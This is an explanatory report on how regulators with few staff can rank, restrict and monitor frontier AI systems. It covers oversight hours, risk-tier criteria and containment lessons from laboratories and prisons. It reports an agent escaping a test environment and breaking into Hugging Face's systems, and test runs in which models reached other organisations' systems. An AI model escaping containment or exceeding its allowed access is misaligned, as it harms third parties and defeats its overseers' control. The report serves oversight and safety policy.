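# Restricting and monitoring frontier AI systems with limited oversight staff

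## What has to be overseen, and how many people there are to do it

A frontier AI system is an AI model at or near the current limit of capability, together with the tools and access people give it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build well-known ones, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with them. The tools matter a great deal to anyone who has to check such a system. A model that only answers questions in a chat window can do harm only through a person who acts on its answers. When the same model is connected to a command line, passwords and the internet, its output changes files and sends messages without a person in between.

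An agent is a running copy of a model that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, reports current uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, so a few models can produce a very large amount of activity.

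In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. European officials had no part in discovering the breach. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

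### The overseers and their options

A company's own staff have the most direct access to its systems. They can read internal logs and, if their managers allow it, stop an agent within minutes, but their employer earns its money from the systems they check. Government bodies do not have that conflict of interest, but they see only what a law or a voluntary agreement gives them access to. The main ones are the European Union's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside evaluators are research groups and firms that test models independently of the developer. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff, as METR's six do at Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to take in evaluators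 from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees.

All of these people can monitor closely or broadly. In close monitoring, assigned staff examine a few systems or companies continuously or almost continuously. Broad monitoring covers many systems more lightly, through reports, random samples, automated checks and occasional visits. The AI Office began enforcement with broad monitoring. On 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, and another set to developers of advanced models about safety and security.

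A restriction limits who may use a system, what it may access, how many copies run, or whether it runs at all. The US Commerce Department imposed one in 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

These options all draw on a scarce resource, oversight capacity, which is the number of hours competent staff have to examine systems in a given period. Close monitoring uses the most capacity per system. Restriction can save some, because staff don't have to watch for actions a system has no means of taking, but they still have to check that the restriction holds.

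### Noticing and preventing

Monitoring alone does not prevent failures. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between control and oversight in the supervision of AI in general. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight detects failures, repairs them, or creates incentives to avoid future ones. Restriction is a form of control, while most monitoring is a form of oversight.

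Their example of a case in between is anomaly detection, where no one watches all the time but an alarm calls someone to step in. Stepping in is an act of control, and without the power to do it, that person would know about the problem but be unable to stop it. Timing also matters, because a reviewer who reads a transcript the next morning cannot prevent what an agent did in four seconds the evening before, whatever the reviewer's powers.

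Overseers cannot rely on restrictions alone. Manheim and Homewood explain that limits set in advance work well for something like a fuel-injector pump, which runs too fast for human supervision but whose whole range of behaviour engineers can specify. Nobody can specify everything a general-purpose agent might do, and where the definition of permitted behaviour is incomplete, some human judgement has to continue while the system runs. They also warn that a person who is there merely to approve a computed decision adds only the appearance of supervision. An overseer must understand a system well enough to recognise when it fails, which is why oversight capacity is defined by competent attention rather than headcount.

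The government bodies differ sharply in what they can do after they notice a problem. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) adds that the European Commission, which includes the Office, can interview company staff during investigations and bar a firm from the EU market.

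The reach of these powers into laboratories is disputed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and that it was therefore unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier maintains that the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

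AISI has no policing power, and its dealings with AI companies are voluntary. The same is true of CAISI, which has less influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the export controls on Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. So the American government had the power to restrict models and used it, but the people who examine models had little say in how. Influence is still useful without legal power. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

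### Counting the staff

Published figures for the EU AI Office's staff in 2026 range from about 35 to 145, mostly because they count different things. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units: regulation and compliance, AI safety, excellence in AI and robotics, AI for societal good, innovation and policy coordination, and health and life sciences. Judging by their names, only the compliance and safety units work mainly on checking advanced models.

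*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown of the European Commission's AI Office, from a Commission official: 145 staff, of whom 34 work in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Next Web gives 36 for the unit that evaluates cutting-edge models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that earlier in the year Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. The New York Times reported about 40 at the end of September. The figures of 36, 38 and roughly 40 are very probably all counts of the safety unit, and differ by a few people because of rounding, vacancies and departures.

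Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", a figure that could describe either unit. There seem to be about 40 people working on AI safety, or a little over 70 including the compliance team.

*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October 2026 AFP story in The New Indian Express, puts the whole Office at around 125 people, about 20 fewer than in July. It seems more likely that this figure is out of date than that the Office shrank, because it is close to the total reported a year earlier.

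The EU's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced an office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In early 2025 the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85, with only around 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. AP reported that the Office "is now expanding" by 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed these posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent scientists, appointed for two-year terms, advises the Office on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), but they are not inspectors.

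AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report, says that eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter asking the Commission to increase its staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, summarises what is probably the same letter and names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories. Its summary mentions using the new powers fully but gives no staff target. The figure of 160 therefore rests on the Czech report, though Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, puts the probable need at over 150.

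The UK has more people overseeing AI than the EU does, but they have less legal backing. AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A Bloomberg columnist writes in Mint that the technical staff had passed 100 by September 2026. The columnist puts the annual budget at about £66 million and mentions £240 million from the government in 2025, presumably for several years. The EU AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer published in 2025, and may well have to spend some of it on work other than checking models.

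CAISI has the smallest budget. Transformer reports that it has about $15 million this year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The Mint column's figure of "$10 million a year" evidently leaves out the loan. Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Based on the 2025 count of 250 staff at AISI, CAISI would have fewer than about 83 people.

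### From people to hours

A headcount means little unless it is compared with the workload, so the calculation below compares the two. It uses The Next Web's count of 36 people and assumes that each works 1,600 hours a year and spends half of that time examining models and companies. The other half goes on legal procedure, correspondence, guidance and training, which seems reasonable for an office with well over 100 responsibilities. Readers can change any of these assumptions.

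36 × 1,600 × ½ = 28,800 hours of examination a year

The last assumption is that the staff spread these hours evenly over 30 providers, roughly the number of companies that received the August requests on training data. Each provider then gets 960 hours, or about 0.6 of one person's working year. The Next Web lists four systemic risks from Commission guidance: biological attack, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation. An equal split among these risks gives each one 240 hours per provider. That is six 40-hour weeks a year for a question such as whether any of a company's models could help someone build a biological weapon.

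The result depends most on the assumed number of providers. Thirty is too low as a count of everyone who offers a general-purpose model, and too high as a count of the handful at the frontier. The table shows the result for other numbers of providers, with the equivalent in full-time examiners in brackets. The column for five providers is only illustrative.

| Staff | Examination hours a year | Each of 30 providers | Each of 5 providers |
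|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (unit that evaluates frontier models) | 28,800 | 960 (0.6) | 5,760 (3.6) |
| 72 (safety and compliance units together) | 57,600 | 1,920 (1.2) | 11,520 (7.2) |
| 160 (target attributed to the open letter) | 128,000 | 4,267 (2.7) | 25,600 (16) |

Concentrating the present 36 people on five companies gives each company more attention than spreading 160 people over 30 would. Touzet argues for this concentration on the small number of providers with the most capable models. Even so, 3.6 people cannot watch a company continuously, because staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five and a half people on the same working year.

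Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If that level held for a year, it would amount to about 263 million agent-hours. The AI Office's 28,800 hours would cover roughly one agent-hour in 9,100, even if its staff ignored every other company and could read as fast as agents work, which they cannot. The AI Office does not have this task, and the comparison gives only an order of magnitude, but at that scale no plausible hiring plan would let people look at everything.

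Anthropic relies on software, rather than staff, to check every agent action before it takes effect. The software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The figures, which come from Anthropic, don't show whether those 50 are the ones that most need human review. The company says it will bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices.

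The overseers with the best access to a model are also short of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint in Anthropic's ordinary engineering as Claude, the company's model, writes more of the code.

### Why money alone does not close the gap

Some regulators plainly lack money. The UK has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch AI, and several told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the law was largely adequate for discrimination and rights harms but that they lacked the resources to apply it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the budget of one, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. These regulators deal with AI in use, whereas checking frontier models takes specialists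 who are hard to hire even with a larger budget.

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer's 2025 article on the AI Office found that the Office's job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. EU pay scales are rigid, so an additional million euros funds more posts at the same salary but does little to attract the people the Office wants. AISI can pay above normal civil-service rates, but many of its technical staff still took a pay cut to join.

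The hiring rules further reduce the number of candidates. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring also takes months, and candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the Office could hire more. Many of these people move to the United States, London or Paris, and few want to work in Brussels.

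The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slowly hiring can go. Applications closed in December 2024, and the job was still empty nine months later. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. AISI, which accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, grew much faster. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Because the overseers recruit from one another, a hire for AISI can be a loss for the AI Office.

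Politics has also constrained oversight in the United States. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, and a narrower one would raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the narrower bill to let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". Neither amount of funding would by itself require companies to act on CAISI's findings.

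Even a well-paid, fully staffed team can do little without access to the model it needs to examine. AISI had early access to Mythos because Anthropic granted it. The AI Office and its external evaluators struggled for months to get the same model, and at that time they could only ask. Virkkunen told parliament that from August 2026 companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models, so the EU should depend less on their consent. But the long wait for Mythos followed American export-control orders, which the EU cannot lift by fining a company, and an EU official speaking anonymously to AFP admitted that the same thing could happen again.

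## Choosing the systems that need close monitoring

An overseer with enough staff to examine about five companies closely has to choose those companies and decide which of their systems to examine. The usual method is to sort systems into risk tiers, with all systems in a tier receiving the same level of restriction and monitoring. Sorting also takes staff time. The quickest criteria to apply, such as the size of a model or of its developer, are only rough guides to danger, and the more informative ones require testing or inside knowledge.

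### Two ways to rank a system wrongly

A ranking can put a dangerous system in a low tier, where it gets little more than a questionnaire and an occasional spot check, and its developer may be the only party able to notice a problem. It can also put a harmless system in a high tier, which takes up examiners' time. On the assumptions used earlier for the EU AI Office, each of five closely monitored companies gets 5,760 hours of examination a year. If one of the five does not need it, a fifth of the Office's examination time is wasted.

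A test that misses fewer dangerous systems tends to flag more harmless ones, which leaves a small staff less time for each flagged system. Suppose an overseer has to rank 100 systems, four of them dangerous (the numbers are invented). A broad test flags 15 systems, three dangerous and 12 harmless. A strict test flags only five, two dangerous and three harmless. The AI Office's 28,800 hours would allow 1,920 hours for each flagged system under the broad test and 5,760 under the strict one, but the strict test would leave one more dangerous system without close examination. An office with 160 staff could use the broad test and still spend about 8,500 hours on each flagged system.

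Putting a harmless system in the high tier is also easier to correct than putting a dangerous one in the low tier. Staff who spend months on the harmless system will probably realise that it is harmless, and can move it down. Nobody is examining the dangerous system, so that mistake may last until something goes wrong. It makes sense to put doubtful cases in the high tier at the start, when an error means only an unnecessary round of tests, and to be stricter about which systems get permanent staff.

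### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains the appeal of compute thresholds. Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released, which is too late if someone has already stolen it or done harm with it. A developer plans its compute before training begins and can report the figure in advance, so the overseer mainly has to check that the figure is true. Few systems would need monitoring, because frontier training is so expensive. Belfield thinks governments could focus on five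 to ten companies, each with one or two such runs a year.

His argument assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models, and he acknowledges that it would be much weaker otherwise. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that assumption. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text. "Reasoning" models gained much of their ability afterwards, through further training and through extra computation while they work on an answer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have put the weaker model in the higher tier. California's law partly addresses this problem by counting later training towards its threshold, but it doesn't count the computation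 a model uses while answering.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Belfield estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is already above the EU threshold. He thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 20,000 times the EU threshold, could be possible by 2030. By then, many models far behind the frontier could exceed the threshold. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that such thresholds will eventually catch small firms that may be unable to comply.

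Meanwhile, dangerous abilities are getting cheaper. Ball expects any capability to cost about a tenth as much after roughly a year. Cheaper chips account for some of that drop, but they don't change the number of operations needed. Better algorithms account for the rest, and they need fewer operations, so capable models can stay below the threshold. The same threshold can therefore produce both ranking errors at once.

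The EU can partly remedy this because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. But Caputo asks how the AI Office would find the staff to evaluate every general-purpose model. He expects the compute figure to become the cutoff in practice, even though the Act treats it only as a presumption.

### The size of the company

Ball would rather regulate companies than models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, which would make it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Companies last longer, and a rule that applies to a company can cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those it uses only internally. Ball proposes a voluntary scheme of private certification, in which developers receive protection from some lawsuits, but his argument applies equally to a government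 choosing whom to inspect.

Company size is also easy to check, since revenue and spending appear in accounts. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress based on its own policy framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

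A young company can have a very capable model before it has many customers, so its revenue is a poor guide to danger. Research spending is a better guide for such companies because they spend the money before they earn it. Neither figure would catch a small group that adapts someone else's powerful model. A large company may also run dozens of harmless models and one dangerous one, so the overseer still has to decide which of its systems need close monitoring. California has still not settled which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53.

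### Tested capability

Tests come closer to showing an overseer whether a system could do serious harm. AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. A model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards.

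This criterion costs far more to apply than reading a compute figure. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes an AI Office tender worth €9.08 million for contractors to help assess risks. That is almost a fifth of the Office's reported €46.5 million budget, though the contracts may well run for several years. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risk. Much of the money goes on developing tests, which the Office can reuse on other models.

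Even a good test can miss behaviour that is rare or that appears only in long use, as OpenAI found with a model built to run for long periods. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found only three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The incident rate was about one in 47,000 runs. If every run had carried the same risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of showing at least one incident, and a 95% chance would have required about 140,000 runs. The risk was surely uneven, though, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models' access mattered more here than their abilities, and a capability score does not measure access.

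### Tools, agents and internal use

Deployment criteria cover which tools a system has, whether it can use the internet, how many agents run at once, and who uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows why a company's internal systems can deserve a higher tier than the products it sells. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs, and call on other AI systems. Two systems built on the same model can therefore belong in different tiers.

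Applying these criteria requires information from inside the company. When a company sells a model, the regulator can learn about it from customers, researchers and journalists. Internal systems get no such outside reports, and their tools and permissions can change from one week to the next. The table gives Kwon and Casper's January 2026 assessment of how three laws and one federal bill deal with internal systems.

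| Law or bill | Internal use | New assessments or reports | What the regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Apparently covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | After a "material" change, as judged by the provider | Detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Covered, but the trigger term "extensively" has no definition | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Risk summaries without test data; incidents within 15 days |
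| New York RAISE Act | Covered, with the same undefined term | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Risk summaries without test data; incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No enforcement before outside release | Annual updates to Congress | Code and model weights, if it already knows which company to ask |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

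The EU's position is less clear than it appears in the table. Kwon and Casper consider the research exemption narrow because it applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research. But the Act also has the disputed exemption for testing before release, which does not cover tests under real-world conditions. The European Commission says companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market.

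An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* repeated the Commission's view that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That view doesn't help an overseer decide which test environments to examine before a model escapes.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. Constantin's outlet had not verified the report. The first requests to leading developers covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This is a question about deployment, and the answers could help the Office rank systems that the companies have never released.

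### A procedure for a small staff

The criteria work better in sequence than alone. An overseer can start by listing every company that has trained a model above a compute threshold or spends heavily on AI research. Requiring both, as Anthropic's framework does for companies without large revenues, gives a shorter list but misses more companies that should be on it. Each listed company then reports its most capable systems, released or not, with their tools and the number of agents. The overseer depends on the company's honesty, so false answers need a penalty. Mondaq explains that providers in the EU already risk fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

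Examiners should next test only the systems on those lists, each in the form people actually use. If employees have a helpful-only version with a command line, testing the public chatbot instead would lead examiners to rank the internal system too low. Examiners then need to consider the test results together with what the system can access. A model that is good at finding software flaws might stay in a middle tier while it has no outside connection, and move to close monitoring once it gets one.

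Systems below the top tier need escalation triggers, which are conditions set in advance for moving a system from broad to close monitoring or to restriction. A useful trigger is an event that two people would agree has happened, such as a system gaining internet access, the number of agents rising tenfold, a test score passing a set mark, or a company missing a deadline for answering questions. "Material change" is a weak trigger when the provider decides what is material. The AI Act contains a simple escalation path. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers to a formal request are insufficient.

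The threshold for monitoring a system more closely should be much lower than the threshold for stopping it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on that scale. An overseer who assigned staff only to systems that posed a comparable risk might well have given a low tier to the systems behind the Hugging Face break-in.

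Rankings also need revision after a jump in capability or an incident, and the revision should cover similar systems at other companies. The break-in involved OpenAI's models, but it seems to have prompted the review in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own. Some systems also have to move down the ranking, because staff hours are limited. If the AI Office added a sixth company to its five without removing one, the staff hours available for each would fall from 5,760 to 4,800.

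### Which risks come first

Ranking AI systems also requires deciding which dangers to rank them by, and people who follow the AI Office disagree about this. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that cyber risk was a possible place to start. The argument for starting there is that the harm has already happened. The Hugging Face break-in involved both offensive hacking and loss of control, two of the four systemic risks that The Next Web lists from Commission guidance. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also says that current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity, though she warns of graver ones later, such as biological weapons.

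Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She told Dagens PS that enforcement should consider the whole range of risks and not be steered by headlines. There was already pressure to focus on cybersecurity in May 2026, months before the break-in, when members of the European Parliament were calling for urgent action on the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

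Part of the disagreement is about which risks belong on the list. The Commission statement quoted by AP names five systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, which are missing from The Next Web's list of four. Some of these harms are unlikely to produce a dramatic incident. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares that AI can be persuasive even when users know they are talking to a chatbot. Millions of slightly manipulative conversations might never make the news, while a biological attack would make the news only after monitoring had failed.

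Touzet's and Lazaro Cabrera's views differ less than they first seem to. Touzet also says that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no visible warning has occurred, and her main demand is about which companies to examine. Examining fewer companies leaves more time for each risk. Suppose the AI Office reserved 60% of its examination time for cyber offence and loss of control, and divided the rest equally among the other three risks on the Commission's list. With five companies, each of those three risks would get 768 hours per company a year, or about 19 working weeks. With 30 companies, each would get 128 hours, or about three weeks.

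A share fixed in advance would also keep some attention on less visible risks when the next incident makes headlines. It would not cover harm to people's rights from less advanced systems at other companies. National authorities enforce the EU's rules for many of those systems, so protecting people from that harm depends on their staff as well as the AI Office's.

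## Containment methods borrowed from laboratories, prisons and nuclear plants

Once an overseer has ranked the systems, containing the most dangerous ones can save a lot of staff time. Containment restricts a system to keep its effects within a defined boundary even if it behaves badly. This can save time because a reliable barrier works around the clock, whereas keeping one person on watch at all hours takes several staff. Most ideas for containing AI come from disease laboratories, high-security prisons, nuclear plants and computers with no network connection. None of these settings holds anything quite like an AI agent, so an overseer has to check how much of each idea still applies.

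### Laboratory levels

Laboratories assess how dangerous a microbe is before deciding how to handle it. The UK sorts microbes into four hazard groups, which the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) defines by the microbes' effect on healthy people. Group 1 is unlikely to cause disease, and group 2 can cause it but is unlikely to spread. Groups 3 and 4 both cause severe disease, but group 4 is likely to spread and usually has no effective vaccine or treatment. The better-known Biosafety Levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the laboratory instead of the microbe, and each level adds stricter precautions. In the strictest laboratories, fans keep the air pressure lower than outside so air leaks in rather than out. Filters clean the air before it leaves, and staff change their clothes and shower on the way out.

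Containment laboratories work without anyone watching the microbes, so staff spend their hours maintaining and testing the equipment. In its *Sixth Report* of 2008, the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills stressed that such laboratories are expensive to run and need steady funding and trained, vetted staff. It also noted that past escapes had often followed a breakdown in procedure.

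Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on these laboratory levels when it wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. Each level specified the safeguards a model needed once it could do certain dangerous things. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for some models, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using them to make chemical or biological weapons.

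Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and kept only part of this scheme. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still uses the levels to describe the protections on existing models. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include software that screens for dangerous content, extra access for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. For future models, it dropped the fixed lists of controls, which it had come to consider "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but does not specify how they should do so.

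Anthropic's promise to pause also became conditional. The company now commits to delaying a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors near that level of capability have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. A disease laboratory, by contrast, needs a licence to work with the most dangerous animal viruses, whatever laboratories elsewhere are doing.

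When explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described difficulty determining how dangerous its models are, a problem microbiologists rarely have because they usually know which virus they are storing. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Longer studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone, citing a report in which the research institute RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

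An inspector can check a list of controls fairly quickly, but judging a safety argument takes an expert who understands the model, and two experts may well disagree. Moving from lists to arguments therefore makes the policy more adaptable but requires more time from experts, who are an overseer's scarcest staff. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, though they would also need staff.

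The hazard groups take into account whether a treatment exists, and so how well the outside world could cope with an escape. This criterion deserves more use in AI, and an overseer could rank systems partly by it. For example, a model that finds flaws that software makers can repair within a day is less dangerous than one that finds equally serious flaws in hospital equipment that nobody can update.

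### The leak at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. Two neighbouring organisations on the Pirbright site handled the live virus under the strictest containment category for animal diseases. The Institute for Animal Health used small amounts for research, while the company Merial grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Both had been using the outbreak strain, which scientists did not believe was circulating in nature.

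Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, reported that investigators found no fault in the high-security laboratories' air pressure or filters that could explain the foot-and-mouth outbreak. The drains were the likely source. Merial disinfected its waste with chemicals, but Spratt's group was not convinced that this killed all the virus at such a scale. The waste then ran through old pipes to a second treatment plant, which Merial shared with another organisation. The Health and Safety Executive found cracks in the pipes, tree roots growing through them, and unsealed manholes. It concluded that virus had probably leaked into the soil, and that construction vehicles had probably carried the soil past the first infected farm. Neither investigation could prove which of the two organisations the virus came from.

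People had known for several years that the pipes needed replacing. The two organisations and Defra, the government department responsible, discussed it at length, but nobody found the money. Spratt also found that the Institute's safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste was likely to contain live virus, although Merial's site director did. The director was also Merial's lead safety officer, which Spratt considered a potential conflict of interest. Defra had a similar problem, because it licensed and inspected the site while paying for about 65% of the Institute's work there.

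The configuration error behind Anthropic's three test incidents was similarly mundane. In both cases, the people in charge believed a barrier was complete when it wasn't. Containment saves hours of monitoring but adds hours of maintenance, which managers can easily postpone because nothing visible happens when they do. With so few hours for each provider, the EU AI Office might learn more by testing whether barriers still hold than by reading another set of model transcripts.

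Spratt advised that until the repairs were done, work with live virus should continue only if staff completely inactivated the waste before it entered the pipes. The equivalent for an AI company would be to remove a model's passwords and outside connections until someone has checked the test environment. Removing them takes far less time than watching everything the model does in the meantime.

The analogy fails in one important way, because a virus can escape through a gap in containment but does not search for one. A capable AI agent with a task to finish may try many routes, including one that its overseers never thought to test. A good safety record with viruses is therefore weak evidence that similar precautions would hold an AI system. Unlike a virus in a freezer, an AI system can also change quickly, since a company can give a model new tools in an afternoon.

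### Supermax prisons

Prisons have always had to contain inmates who plan. People often ask how AI could do much damage if it is stuck inside a computer. In the blog post *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Said (2023) answers with the case of Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, who led Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. Guzmán continued to run the cartel from prison through other people and bribed "nearly everyone" there. Said argues that someone who can only communicate can still get others to act for him.

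Said then compares that prison with how companies treated AI in 2023. Guzmán could talk to only a few people outside and had no internet access, while chatbots were open to anyone online, and AI models had read much of the internet and could still search it. There was also only one Guzmán, but companies were increasingly publishing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone copy and alter it. Said wants security for powerful agents to be at least as strong as at the "supermax" prison in Colorado that now holds Guzmán. At a minimum, that would mean very limited access and no publication of the weights.

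A supermax prison keeps inmates alone in their cells for most of the day and tightly limits and screens their letters, calls and visits. These restrictions reduce the number of people an inmate can influence and leave staff with few enough messages to read properly. The same method could work for an AI system. If a model can contact only three approved services, an examiner has only three kinds of traffic to understand.

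Watching an inmate is a poor substitute for a secure cell. In July 2015 Joaquín Guzmán escaped from Altiplano, a maximum-security prison in central Mexico, through a tunnel that opened in the floor of his shower. A camera covered his cell but, for privacy, not the shower area. Monitoring also depends on staff doing their rounds, and guards failed to do theirs on the night Jeffrey Epstein died in a New York jail in 2019.

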